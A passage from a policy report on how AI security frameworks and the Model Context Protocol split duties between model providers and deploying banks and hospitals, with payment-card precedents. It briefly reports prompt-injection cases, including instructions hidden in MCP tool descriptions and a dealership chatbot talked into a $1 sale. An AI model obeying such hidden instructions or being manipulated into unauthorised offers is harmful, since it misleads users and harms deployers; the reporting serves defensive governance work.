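| Encryption of stored data | Encrypt files and protect the keys | Partly: the provider controls the storage that it hosts |
| Contracts | Agree terms on data, liability and model changes | No |
| Version pinning | Keep using one tested version of a model | No, unless the bank hosts the model |

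Banks can carry out four of the nine controls alone, can do part of the work on three, and usually need the provider for the other two. A bank that hosts the model on its own machines could also handle service quality, encryption and version pinning, bringing its total to seven. It would still need the model's developer to agree contract terms and answer questions about the training data. A bank that relies on hosted services throughout would need help with five. How to classify acceptance testing is debatable, because a bank can run the tests whenever it likes but may not know when to run them again.

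In the version pinning entry of its guide for banks, FINOS wants suppliers to number their versions clearly, describe each change in release notes, announce new and retiring versions in advance, and let customers stay on an old version for a reasonable time. It also says that "production systems should not be forcibly updated by the supplier". Several of these demands use "must", but they appear in a list of things that the bank should "seek and contractually ensure". If a provider ignores them, the bank has failed to carry out the control, and the provider has broken no FINOS rule.

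FINOS's separate cloud project has a shorter control on the same subject. It requires applications to stay on a tested version of a model, which FINOS says is meant to protect them from changes on the provider's side. This short version places no requirement on the provider.

Bank employees and consultants led the work on the first version of the framework, so provider pressure probably doesn't explain this pattern. More likely, FINOS wrote the framework for banks and could not give orders to anyone else. A list of controls in which the customer does everything is therefore weak evidence of provider influence. Weak wording in the few demands FINOS did make of providers would be better evidence. Its wording on version pinning is fairly strong, but its softest demand, that suppliers should "ideally" offer a place to test new versions, is also one of the more expensive to meet.

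### The cost of one unannounced model update

Suppose 500 deployers use the same model, and the provider sometimes changes it without telling them. Each deployer runs a $2,000 test of its system every week to catch such changes. Now suppose the provider announces its four yearly updates in advance, which costs it $2 million. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Without notice | With notice |
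|---|---|---|
| Tests per deployer each year | 52 | 4 |
| Cost per deployer | $104,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost for all 500 deployers | $52 million | $4 million |
| Provider's cost | $0 | $2 million |
| Total cost | $52 million | $6 million |

Advance notice saves the deployers $48 million at a cost of $2 million. It also protects their customers better than the weekly test, which detects a change three and a half days late on average, even if it never misses one. A deployer with notice can test the new version before using it.

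A test may miss a change to the model, because language models give varying answers even when nobody has changed them. FINOS tells banks not to expect an AI system to pass every test. If a chatbot gets 190 of 200 test questions right one week and 186 the next, the provider may have changed the model, or the difference may be chance. A bank that knows about an update can run a larger test then, instead of trying to interpret small differences every week.

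Only a fairly large change in the assumptions would reverse this result. The provider's $2 million comes to $4,000 per deployer, the price of two tests, so notice saves money overall if it spares each deployer more than two tests a year. Deployers that kept a monthly test for other problems would still save $36 million between them. If they had been testing only four times a year, notice would not reduce their testing costs, though they could time the tests better. With 20 deployers, the saving would be $1.92 million, slightly less than the provider's cost, so a strict duty might not make sense for a very small provider.

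The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the general principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law can often reduce the total cost of accidents by charging them to the party that can avoid them most cheaply. This party, the least-cost avoider, need not have done anything wrong. In the example, the provider is the least-cost avoider because it already knows when it will change the model, while 500 deployers have to spend money to find out.

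Whom a standard names matters mainly because negotiating costs money. Each deployer would pay up to $96,000 a year for notice, and the provider would sell it for anything above $4,000, so if negotiating were free they would reach a deal whichever of them the standard named. But a small bank usually has to accept the standard contract, and 500 separate negotiations would use up some of the saving. A shared control can replace those negotiations. Even if the provider raised each customer's bill by $4,000 to cover its cost, every customer would be much better off.

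Providers may not do this unprompted. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them don't bear the losses. In one of their examples, American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal, unless the bank could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could more easily blame the customer, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argued that British bank staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

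The provider in the example has a similar incentive problem. It saves $2 million by not giving notice, while other companies pay for the $52 million in tests. Competition could correct this if customers switched to a provider that gave notice, but switching is expensive. Contracts that limit a provider's liability further weaken its incentive to give notice.

Real providers do better than the one in the example. The largest already let customers choose a dated version of a model and announce when they will retire it. The main difficulty is changes that the version number doesn't reveal. FINOS lists several, including edits to a model's hidden instructions, new hardware, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. Any of these can change the answers a bank gets.

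A useful control therefore has to define what counts as an update. A provider can comply with a rule that covers only new version numbers and still surprise its customers, but if the rule covers every adjustment, customers may get several notices a day and stop reading them. One workable definition would cover any change that noticeably alters answers in the provider's tests, or that its engineers expect will do so.

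Even with a good definition, people may disagree about whose update caused a problem. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD switched off part of its chatbot after the chatbot swore at a customer and criticised the company. DPD blamed an error after a system update. FINOS links to the story in its entry on model changes, but DPD did not make clear whether the fault was in the underlying model or in its own software.

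### Which controls deployers should keep

Providers can give three good reasons for leaving work with deployers. The deployer knows how it uses the model, is already legally accountable, and has to test its systems anyway.

The strongest argument for assigning some controls to deployers is that they know things about their business that the model's developer doesn't. CoSAI describes a customer who persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The developer could not have known the dealership's prices or who had authority to approve a discount. The dealership could easily have prevented the problem by not letting the chatbot make offers, so the deployer is the least-cost avoider for this kind of failure.

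On legal accountability, CoSAI cites a case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. That was sensible, because the passenger had dealt only with the airline. But no other company was in the case, and the tribunal did not decide how an airline and its software supplier should divide such a loss or who should have tested the chatbot. A bank can be fully accountable to its customers and still have a good case for more help from its supplier.

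The argument that deployers have to test anyway justifies only part of the work. In the example, once the provider starts giving notice, deployers still run four tests a year because only they can check their own uses. The argument doesn't justify the other 48 tests.

Giving providers too much responsibility is also dangerous. If a model developer had to pay for every loss, a bank would have less reason to supervise its chatbot or restrict the chatbot's access to accounts. The provider would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. The least-cost test therefore works better on one control at a time than on AI risk as a whole.

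| Control | Who should carry it out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the bank's own use of the model | Deployer | Only the bank knows what a correct answer looks like |
| Staff access and filtering of internal data | Deployer | The provider can't see the bank's systems |
| Human review of decisions about customers | Deployer | The bank makes the decision and can reverse it |
| Notice of changes, with release notes | Provider | One announcement serves every customer |
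| Keeping an old version available | Provider, for a limited time | Nobody else can do it, but running several versions uses scarce computing power |
| Testing against widely known attacks | Provider first, then deployer | The provider can test the model once, but each application adds its own weaknesses |
| Checking the provider's security | An independent assessor | One thorough check can replace hundreds of superficial ones |

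Most of the nine FINOS mitigations look reasonable by this test. Banks are the right party to filter their data, control access and test their applications. Version pinning is the clearest example of a control assigned to the wrong party, because the bank has to negotiate for something the provider could offer everyone.

The case for the customer controls in the AI Controls Matrix is more mixed. Its auditors expect customers to carry out regular red teaming covering a long list of attack techniques. The Cloud Security Alliance limits this to scenarios specific to the customer's applications, which is the right part for a customer to test. But a credit union that only uses a supplier's finished chatbot may lack both the staff to do this and the supplier's permission to attack its system. The repeated instruction to review provider evidence is harder to justify, given the time it takes. If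 500 customers each spend a day reading the same audit report, they spend about two working years in total, and most will lack the expertise to notice what the auditor left out.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a technical specification rather than a list of controls, but it divides security work between its authors and its users in much the same way. Anthropic released it in November 2024. A company can put a small program called an MCP server in front of a tool, such as a database or an email system, so that any AI assistant that follows the protocol can use the tool.

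Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of its technical direction. The foundation started with eight top-tier members: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None was a bank or a hospital, and the closest to representing deployers were Block and Bloomberg, which mainly sell financial services and data.

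The specification sets out security principles, such as getting a user's consent before running a tool. But its November 2025 version states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementers "should" build consent and access controls into their products. Checking whether a user is authorized to connect is optional, and a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool's action. Some requirements are firm. For example, an assistant must not trust a tool's description of what it does unless it trusts the server that the tool comes from.

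An "implementer" could be the company that makes the assistant, the developer of an MCP server, or a bank that connects its own database. A bank that writes its own server takes on part of the security work. If it buys both the assistant and the server, it has to find out whether their makers followed the recommendations, since a product can comply with the protocol without following many of them.

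Complaints about this arrangement began within months. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user may never see. The software developer Simon Willison advised readers to treat the specification's "should" about human approval as a "must". The protocol's defenders could answer that a strict rule would make some products unusable, because a user asked to approve each of 200 harmless searches will soon approve everything without looking.

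The maintainers responded more fully to complaints about logins. The March 2025 version expected an MCP server to handle authorisation itself, and developers at large organisations objected because their companies already had central login systems. The June 2025 version separated authorisation from the server's other work, so a server could rely on an existing login system. It also added security guidance and required assistants to state which server a login was for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to reuse that login elsewhere. These changes saved deployers work and probably made their systems safer.

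In April 2026, the company OX Security reported a weakness in the way MCP starts programs on a user's computer. An application passes MCP's software a command to run, and an attacker who can influence that command can take over the computer. OX Security wanted a fix in MCP's software, but Anthropic regarded the behaviour as expected and left application developers to check the commands they pass on.

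Anthropic's point was reasonable, because this feature is meant to start programs and a protocol has no information about which programs a company wants to run. The least-cost test still suggests putting more protection in the shared libraries that many developers use to build MCP products. A library could block the riskiest commands unless a developer explicitly allowed them. Its maintainers would write that safeguard once, instead of leaving thousands of developers to write their own, which some will forget to do.

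Anthropic was a founding sponsor of CoSAI, whose framework gives the makers of agent platforms primary responsibility for safety controls when an agent uses a tool. Application developers have a supporting role. CoSAI cannot enforce this division of responsibility, but a bank choosing an agent platform could write it into the contract.

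## How a voluntary framework becomes an obligation

When a bank writes CoSAI's voluntary division of duties into a supplier contract, those duties become binding on both companies. Legislators, bank examiners, accreditors, auditors, insurers and judges can also give force to a text that its authors could not impose. Most of them ask whether the text is useful or widely accepted, and few ask who wrote it.

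| Route | How the text binds a deployer | Who checks how it was written |
|---|---|---|
| Law or regulation | A law requires the text, or protects firms that follow it | The legislature or agency, if it chooses to |
| Supervision | Examiners compare the firm's practice with the text | The supervisor, usually without a fixed procedure |
| Accreditation | The firm needs the accreditor's approval to operate or get paid | The accreditor |
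| Contract | A business partner makes compliance a condition of the deal | Nobody, unless one side objects |
| Audit | An auditor reports every gap | The auditor, who judges the criteria more than their authors |
| Insurance | The insurer's price or cover depends on the controls | The insurer, which cares mainly about losses |
| Lawsuit | A court compares the firm's conduct with the text | The opposing side's lawyers and experts |

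US federal agencies come closest to routinely checking who wrote a standard. A 1995 law directs them to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance on that law, reserves the term for standards from bodies that are open, balance different interests, follow due process, hear appeals and seek consensus. Agencies may still use other standards if they explain why, and the circular does not apply to states.

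Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, can protect a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework. The law does not require a balanced committee to write the framework, so a consortium's framework could qualify once enough firms used it. In the EU, the Commission checks the text of a harmonised standard before granting it a presumption of conformity, but does not check who its authors' clients are.

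Supervisors can give a text weight without citing it in a rule. Since 2021, US banking agencies' rules have barred them from penalising a bank merely for departing from guidance, but examiners may still use guidance as an example of sound practice, so a bank that does something different has to explain why. In 2024 the council that coordinates these agencies announced that it would retire its own cyber security assessment tool. It suggested several replacements but said it endorsed none in particular. One was the Profile, a cyber security framework from the Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations. The Profile is appealing because it condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations, a figure reported in American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*.

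Auditors are formally required to check more than supervisors are. American attestation rules require accountants to use criteria that are relevant, complete, measurable and free from bias. But a list of controls can meet these requirements and still assign the customer work that the provider could do more cheaply.

An insurer can turn a control into an obligation with one question on an application form. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer soon agreed to give up the policy. Because insurers pay when a control fails, they have good reason to care whether it works, but less reason to care whether the right party is paying for it.

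Judges have the most freedom to reject an industry's own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged". Following a common framework is therefore evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. A claimant can also ask who wrote the framework, but only after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue.

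These routes can reinforce one another. If a supervisor mentions a framework, banks may put it in their contracts, insurers may ask about it, and a court may then hear that everyone follows it. Each can cite the others' acceptance, even if none of them has looked at who wrote which parts.

### Payment card security

The closest precedent for AI providers writing their customers' rules comes from payment cards. In the early 2000s each card network had its own security programme for merchants. In December 2004 the networks agreed on a common one, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its twelve requirements include restricting access to card data, encrypting it when it is sent over public networks, and testing security regularly. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard.

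Merchants and banks can pay to join the council, comment on drafts and elect a board of advisers. The founding networks kept control of the executive committee, which has the final say.

The council does not enforce the standard. Each network sets rules for the acquiring banks, which process merchants' card payments, and the banks' contracts with merchants require compliance with PCI DSS. A restaurant may have no contract with Visa, but it cannot take Visa cards if it refuses the bank's terms.

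#### Who paid

Merchants paid for new equipment, software and assessments. The National Retail Federation, which represents US retailers, put their early spending at more than $1 billion. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine acquiring banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed its deadline for showing compliance. The banks could pass these fines on to the merchants.

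A breach could cost far more. After hackers stole card data from the shoe and hat retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two acquiring banks, which recovered it from Genesco. Only $10,000 was a fine for non-compliance. The rest was meant to cover fraud and other costs at the banks that had issued the cards. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had complied with the standard and that the charges were unlawful penalties. They settled in 2016, leaving the legal question open, and Genesco reported a gain of about $9 million.

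The restaurant chain P.F. Chang's faced about $1.9 million in charges under Mastercard's rules after a 2014 breach. A federal court ruled that the chain's cyber insurance policy did not cover them, partly because the chain had accepted the liability by contract.

The networks had a serious defence of this arrangement. When a shop lost card numbers, the issuing banks usually refunded customers and replaced their cards, so a shop with poor security could leave other companies to cover most of the cost. The charges moved some of that cost back to the shop.

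But the networks also controlled some of the causes. In 2007 the National Retail Federation complained that retailers had to keep card numbers for up to 18 months to deal with disputed payments. It argued that the best way to protect the numbers was to stop requiring retailers to store them. Visa clarified in 2010 that banks could not require merchants to keep full card numbers after a sale.

American cards also relied on a magnetic stripe that thieves could copy, years after chip cards had become common in Europe. Merchants could not fix that design by securing their own systems better. In October 2015 the card networks made US merchants without chip readers liable for more counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at merchants that had upgraded. Merchants had to buy the readers, and some criminals moved to online fraud, but the switch to chips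 made a stolen number much less useful for counterfeiting a card.

#### Whether security improved

By the end of 2007, more than three-quarters of the largest US merchants had shown Visa that they complied, up from about an eighth two years earlier. Fines evidently persuaded merchants to get assessed, but these figures don't measure how many breaches they avoided.

A 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute found that 64% of compliant organisations had suffered no card data breach in two years, compared with 38% of the others. But Imperva, which sold security products, sponsored the survey, and the compliant organisations may have been better run to begin with.

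Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, went further in 2009, saying that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Verizon, which investigated breaches and sold PCI assessments, later reported much the same. But Verizon also found that only 28% of the organisations it assessed in 2019 had kept up full compliance between annual assessments. At that rate, most breached companies would have been out of compliance even if the standard had no effect on breaches.

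Investigators also look harder after a breach than an assessor does beforehand. The payment processor Heartland passed an assessment in 2008, before it discovered that hackers had stolen data on more than 100 million cards. Visa then removed it from the list of compliant companies. Target passed an assessment in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing data on 40 million cards from its tills. If every breach counts as proof of non-compliance, a breach can never show that the standard itself is inadequate. PCI DSS probably did improve basic security, since many merchants had been storing data they did not need, but nobody has separated its effect from those of better technology and fear of bad publicity.

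#### The retailers' complaint

In December 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a data security case against the hotel group Wyndham. The settlement allowed Wyndham to use a PCI assessment, with some extra conditions, as evidence that it was protecting card data. Three months later the FTC ordered nine assessment companies to explain how they conducted assessments.

The National Retail Federation feared that PCI DSS, a private contract term, was becoming the government's test of reasonable security. In May 2016 it sent the FTC a long paper urging the agency not to rely on the standard and to investigate the council that writes it. The federation argued that the council was not a proper standards body because the card networks controlled it and it lacked the openness, balance and consensus that Circular A-119 describes. Retailers had their own interests, as they were also fighting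 the networks over card fees.

The council answered such criticism by pointing to its merchant members and its consultations. For version 4.0, published in 2022, it received about 6,000 comments from more than 200 organisations. Merchants could comment, but the networks still decided which comments to accept.

The FTC took no public action against the council, and the networks still run it. Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS, so the council can change what Nevada law requires by publishing a new version. Ohio's 2018 law is more cautious. It gives companies a legal defence after a breach, but complying with PCI DSS qualifies them only if they also follow another recognised framework.

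The networks clearly had a conflict of interest and influenced the text. Harm is harder to show, because merchants bore costs that the networks might have reduced, but customers and banks gained some protection. AI providers would have similar power over customers that could not do without their models. But a large bank can negotiate with Microsoft in a way that a restaurant cannot with Visa.

### FINOS and the Cyber Risk Institute seek recognition

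No AI framework has yet become a condition of doing business in the way PCI DSS has. In July 2026 two organisations asked the Financial Stability Board to give theirs more weight. The Board's June draft carried the standard notice that its decisions "shall not be binding". But Mondaq reported that the Board "strongly encourages" directors and senior managers to refer to the practices in it. Freas, Werry and Simon, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, expected those practices to influence supervisors. A framework that the Board named could therefore reach banks in many countries without a new law.

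FINOS asked for recognition of open control libraries, arguing in part that banks are hard to compare when each writes its own controls. It also wanted firms to adopt "versioned, living risk taxonomies maintained by neutral open-source consortia".

In open-source software, "neutral" usually means that no single vendor controls a project. FINOS has a good claim to that description, since financial firms outnumber providers on its board. But banks and providers fund FINOS, and borrowers have no equivalent voice in it, so it is less neutral between the industry and the public. In its answers to the Board, FINOS did not propose a test of neutrality, such as a cap on providers' votes or a duty to disclose contributors' employers.

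A "living" framework raises the problem that Nevada created with PCI DSS. If a regulator recognises whatever version is current, the consortium can change the rules without further approval. Because FINOS numbers its versions, a regulator could instead recognise one version and review the next before accepting it, though each review would delay the update.

FINOS was already presenting its framework to banks as something to show their supervisors. *2 Weeks Out* (Borella, 2026), an invitation to a training workshop, called the framework "a practical standard" and described proving to regulators that AI systems are safe, fair and auditable as a shared challenge. FINOS created the workshop with ControlPlane, one of the consultancies that had led the early work on the framework. FINOS valued a seat at £1,000, but approved applicants could attend free in London. Recognition by the Board would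 presumably increase demand for this training.

The Cyber Risk Institute asked the Board to list its Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in an appendix, next to NIST's. It argued that the framework turns NIST's general principles into control objectives, sample controls and "clear evidentiary expectations" for firms and their regulators.

The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it kept the practices voluntary and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. DIGIT does not mention an endorsement of either framework, though a short news report could easily omit a reference in an appendix. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the Board also wanted firms to define clearly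 when an AI agent must seek human approval. FINOS had asked for human approval checkpoints, but the idea is too common to credit to one respondent.

### Who wrote the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

The framework came out of the Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership between a committee of financial regulators and the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body. The US Treasury released it on 19 February 2026, which made it look like a government document. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* lists the group's participants as senior executives from financial firms, federal and state regulators, and "other key stakeholders". The group's executive members included William Demchak, head of the bank PNC.

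Two organisations have a clear claim to authorship. Treasury and the coordinating council credited the Cyber Risk Institute as co-author, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The consultancy KPMG calls itself a "key contributor and author" in its *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*.

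The same KPMG web page lists "tool providers" among the more than 100 participants but does not name them. The term could cover anything from a large cloud company to a small seller of compliance software. The longer guide, KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), mentions financial firms, trade associations and government agencies but no tool providers. The public accounts suggest that financial firms led the work, but a provider could still have drafted some of the controls.

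KPMG also stands to gain if firms adopt the framework, and its guide ends with the services it can sell them. In 2023 KPMG's global organisation committed about $2 billion over five years to Microsoft's cloud and AI services. Ties like this should be disclosed alongside a list of authors, although this one does not prove that KPMG favoured Microsoft.

The Cyber Risk Institute had also worked directly with cloud companies on its 2022 Cloud Profile, in which more than 50 financial institutions and the major cloud providers agreed on where a bank's responsibilities end and the provider's begin. The institute's *Financial Sector and Cloud Security Providers Complete Initiative To Enhance Cybersecurity* presented this agreement as a way to make contracts easier to agree on. The Cloud Profile drew on the shared responsibility model of the Cloud Security Alliance, whose members include cloud providers,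 and so made that group's work a reference for banks' contracts.

The institute's recommendations to the Financial Stability Board are mixed evidence of whose interests it serves. It recommended an "AI Bill of Materials", which would help a bank check whether its systems use a model later found to be compromised. Providers would have to supply much of the information. But the institute also wanted the Board to shift its focus "away from total engineering transparency" towards testing, monitoring and documentation. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer. The shift would also spare providers some awkward questions and leave banks with more of the testing.

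Adoption is voluntary, and Treasury described the group's work as practical tools rather than prescriptive requirements. But the framework would work well as an examiner's checklist. It has 230 control objectives. All of them apply to firms that rely heavily on AI, and 21 apply to firms that barely use it. A companion guide gives five sample controls for each objective, or 1,150 in total, with examples of the evidence a firm could keep. KPMG stresses that these are illustrations, but an examiner with little time could find it easier to ask for the listed evidence than to assess a different method.

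Lawyers already expect voluntary guidance like this to become an obligation in practice. Lowenstein Sandler notes that state regulators look to such guidance to understand good practice. ZwillGen advises clients to resist any claim that the AI dictionary released alongside the framework sets a binding standard of care, but to expect opponents to cite it as evidence of reasonable governance. ZwillGen also warns against treating the dictionary as Treasury's official view, though that mistake is easy to make with Treasury's name on the press release.

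The more a supervisor relies on a framework, the riskier it becomes for a bank to ignore it. Banks that want recognition for a shared framework may therefore struggle to keep it as flexible as GFMA wants the Board's practices to be.

### Hospitals and the Coalition for Health AI

In American health care, an accreditor has helped write AI guidance. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) began as an informal group of universities, health systems and companies and became a nonprofit in 2024. Its members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon as well as Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford. Some of the health systems also develop AI, so they can be both customers and competitors of the technology companies.

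In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, several CHAI leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. Two federal officials, Micky Tripathi and Troy Tazbaz, were co-authors. Hospitals needed such tests. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of the patients who developed the condition. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of US hospitals using AI or other predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked them for bias.

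The proposal drew criticism because the laboratories might belong to organisations with their own products. Republican members of Congress warned in 2024 that large companies and leading medical centres could be judging their competitors. A start-up might also have to show its model to a laboratory whose owner was building a similar one. Tripathi and Tazbaz gave up their non-voting seats on CHAI's board that summer. In 2025 Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said that CHAI did not speak for the government.

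CHAI replied that it was not a regulator and that hospitals and developers could choose whether to use the laboratories. In late 2024 it published draft rules for certifying the laboratories, which would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect developers' intellectual property. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, also pointed to its thousands of member organisations, which include start-ups and patient groups. Disclosure would help a hospital judge a test report. Broad membership is a weaker answer, since a small patient group cannot spend as much time on drafting as Microsoft can.

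CHAI's best route into hospitals may be through their accreditor rather than through laboratories. In September 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 22,000 American health care organisations, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Hospitals take Joint Commission standards seriously because its accreditation can qualify them for payment by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The AI guidance is voluntary and is not a condition of accreditation, but the two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a certification programme.

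Almost all the direct duties in the guidance fall on hospitals. They should:

- set AI policies and name people to oversee them
- protect patients' data and tell patients about AI use where appropriate
- assess tools for risk and bias, and monitor them after installation
- report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation
- train staff

The guidance addresses vendors mainly through the hospital's purchasing. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool, what its known limits are and whether they examined it for bias. CHAI offers vendors a standard form, the Applied Model Card, for answering such questions. The guidance also recommends contracts that restrict how vendors reuse patient data and give hospitals a right to audit. These protections are valuable, but the hospital has to negotiate for them, as customers do for the FINOS controls on model updates.

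The Joint Commission has no authority over software companies, which explains much of this division even without pressure from vendors. But as a co-author of the guidance, it is less likely to ask whether its partner had a conflict of interest than it would be if the text had come from outside. The federal agency that runs Medicare reviews whether accreditation standards meet Medicare's conditions, but that review does not cover voluntary guidance.

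Other bodies can impose duties on vendors directly. URAC, a smaller accreditor, launched an AI programme in 2025 with separate requirements for developers and users. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required makers of certified health records software to give customers 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supplied. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement. Without it, a hospital would rely more on its own contract and on vendors' willingness to fill in CHAI's form.

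## Safeguards and how well they work

Hospitals and banks would have less to negotiate in their contracts if the groups that write shared standards managed their members' conflicts of interest better. Most safeguards govern one part of the drafting process, such as who edits a control or who can read the draft. Others let a public authority replace the text or supervise the provider directly. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on AI standards, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, computer hardware and central banking.

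### Naming employers and clients

A disclosure rule requires everyone who drafts, comments or votes on a standard to name their employer, and requires consultants to name the clients who pay for their time. It is most useful if the names appear beside individual edits, because a reader could then see, for example, that a cloud company's consultant had proposed making the customer responsible for a test.

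Disclosure rules are practical. Consultancies that lobby the EU institutions already list their clients in a public register, and many standards bodies require members to disclose patents needed to implement a proposed standard.

Patent disclosure rules can also fail when they are vague. Rambus, which designs memory chip technology, belonged to the standards body JEDEC in the early 1990s. It did not disclose patent applications that it later used to demand royalties from makers of standard chips. A US appeals court threw out a fraud verdict against Rambus in 2003, partly because JEDEC's policy had "a staggering lack of defining details". An AI group that asked members to declare "relevant interests" could face the same argument that its rule was too vague, so the rule should list exactly what members have to declare.

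Even complete disclosure may not protect readers. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly, with suggestions from advisers who had studied the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset the difference. A standards committee has other experts who can challenge bad advice, but a small hospital reading the finished text may be in much the same position as the estimators.

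The European Commission cited CEN and CENELEC's commercial interest in selling standards as a reason not to open up the committee's papers. Publishing a list of the AI experts' employers would be unlikely to hurt those sales.

### Stepping aside

A recusal rule keeps members out of decisions in which they have a direct interest. This works well when the interest belongs to one company. If a committee has to decide whether Microsoft's own test report counts as "independent" testing, Microsoft's employees can step aside and plenty of informed members will remain. Recusal would have kept McDonnell & Miller's vice president away from ASME's second letter about his competitor, and ASME's resulting antitrust liability gives standards bodies a reason to enforce such a rule.

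Recusal works badly when a whole industry shares the interest. For example, every provider gains if a standard requires customers to test each model update, while banks that use the models would all benefit from leaving that testing to providers. If everyone with a stake recused themselves, a few academics and consultants would decide. Limiting each side's votes, as ANSI's balance rule does, works better in these cases.

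Recusal from voting may also come too late to limit a member's influence. In a 2006 paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of US drug advisory committees. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant had disclosed a conflict of interest. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any vote the researchers examined, but a recount cannot measure how those people influenced others during the discussion. In standards work, who edits the text probably matters more than who votes, because the group may have agreed on most of the wording before the vote.

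The American College of Chest Physicians adopted a compromise for its 2012 guidelines on blood clots. It let specialists with conflicts explain the evidence but tried to keep them out of the final decisions. An AI standards group could similarly let a provider's engineers explain what they can test, and have someone else draft the rule on who must test it. That person should not come from a bank either, so the group would probably have to pay for an outside editor.

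### Opening drafts and minutes

Public records let outsiders trace a change to the person who proposed it. They also make research possible, such as Simcoe's study of delays, which used the Internet Engineering Task Force's archives. Their main weakness is that members can settle a question by telephone and record only the result.

Publicity can also change what people say in meetings. In 1993 the members of the US central bank's interest rate committee learned that the public would get to read transcripts of their discussions after a delay. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared transcripts from before and after. They found that members prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more, and that the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity. Standards experts might react in the same way, although a company's engineer has to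 consider their employer's wishes as well as their own reputation.

EU law on access to documents does not solve the problem, because it covers only documents that an EU institution holds. When Corporate Europe Observatory used it in May 2025 to request the minutes of one of the AI committee's working groups, the European Commission answered that it did not receive them. The minutes are on the standards bodies' own platform. However, CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they help small firms and civil society take part. The Commission holds those reports, so it could release them without changing how the committee works. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration but has encouraged the Commission to press for more openness.

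### Paying people to take part

Disclosing conflicts of interest does not help a consumer group that has nobody to send to standards meetings. The EU tries to solve that problem with grants to Small Business Standards, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC, which total about €4.2 million a year.

The funding gives the four groups a say before drafting begins, because the European Commission consults all of them before it requests standards. According to the Commission, the grants cover most of the groups' costs. Both the funding and the groups' activity grew between 2015 and 2023, but the funding may not have caused the increase in activity, because the EU was also passing more laws that relied on standards. The best sign that the funding helps is that Small Business Standards leads a drafting group, which gives it more influence than most companies have.

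Still, if a full-time expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's entire grant of €366,000 would pay for fewer than four to cover every subject it follows. The organisations also told the Commission's evaluators about problems that money only partly solves, including slow procedures, a lack of skills and the way standards bodies govern themselves. Because the Commission funds these organisations and will later judge the finished standards, they may hesitate to criticise its decisions.

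These grants leave out many deployers. A regional bank with 500 employees doesn't count as a small business under EU rules, even though it is too small to employ a standards specialist. Consortia could use their own fees to support such deployers. For example, one $200,000 Platinum membership of FINOS would fund nearly two experts at the assumed cost.

### Letting deployers agree first

Providers that belong to several consortia can agree on a position before they meet their customers. Customers could do the same by meeting alone and ranking the controls they want before asking providers what is feasible. This would give customers more influence over the first draft.

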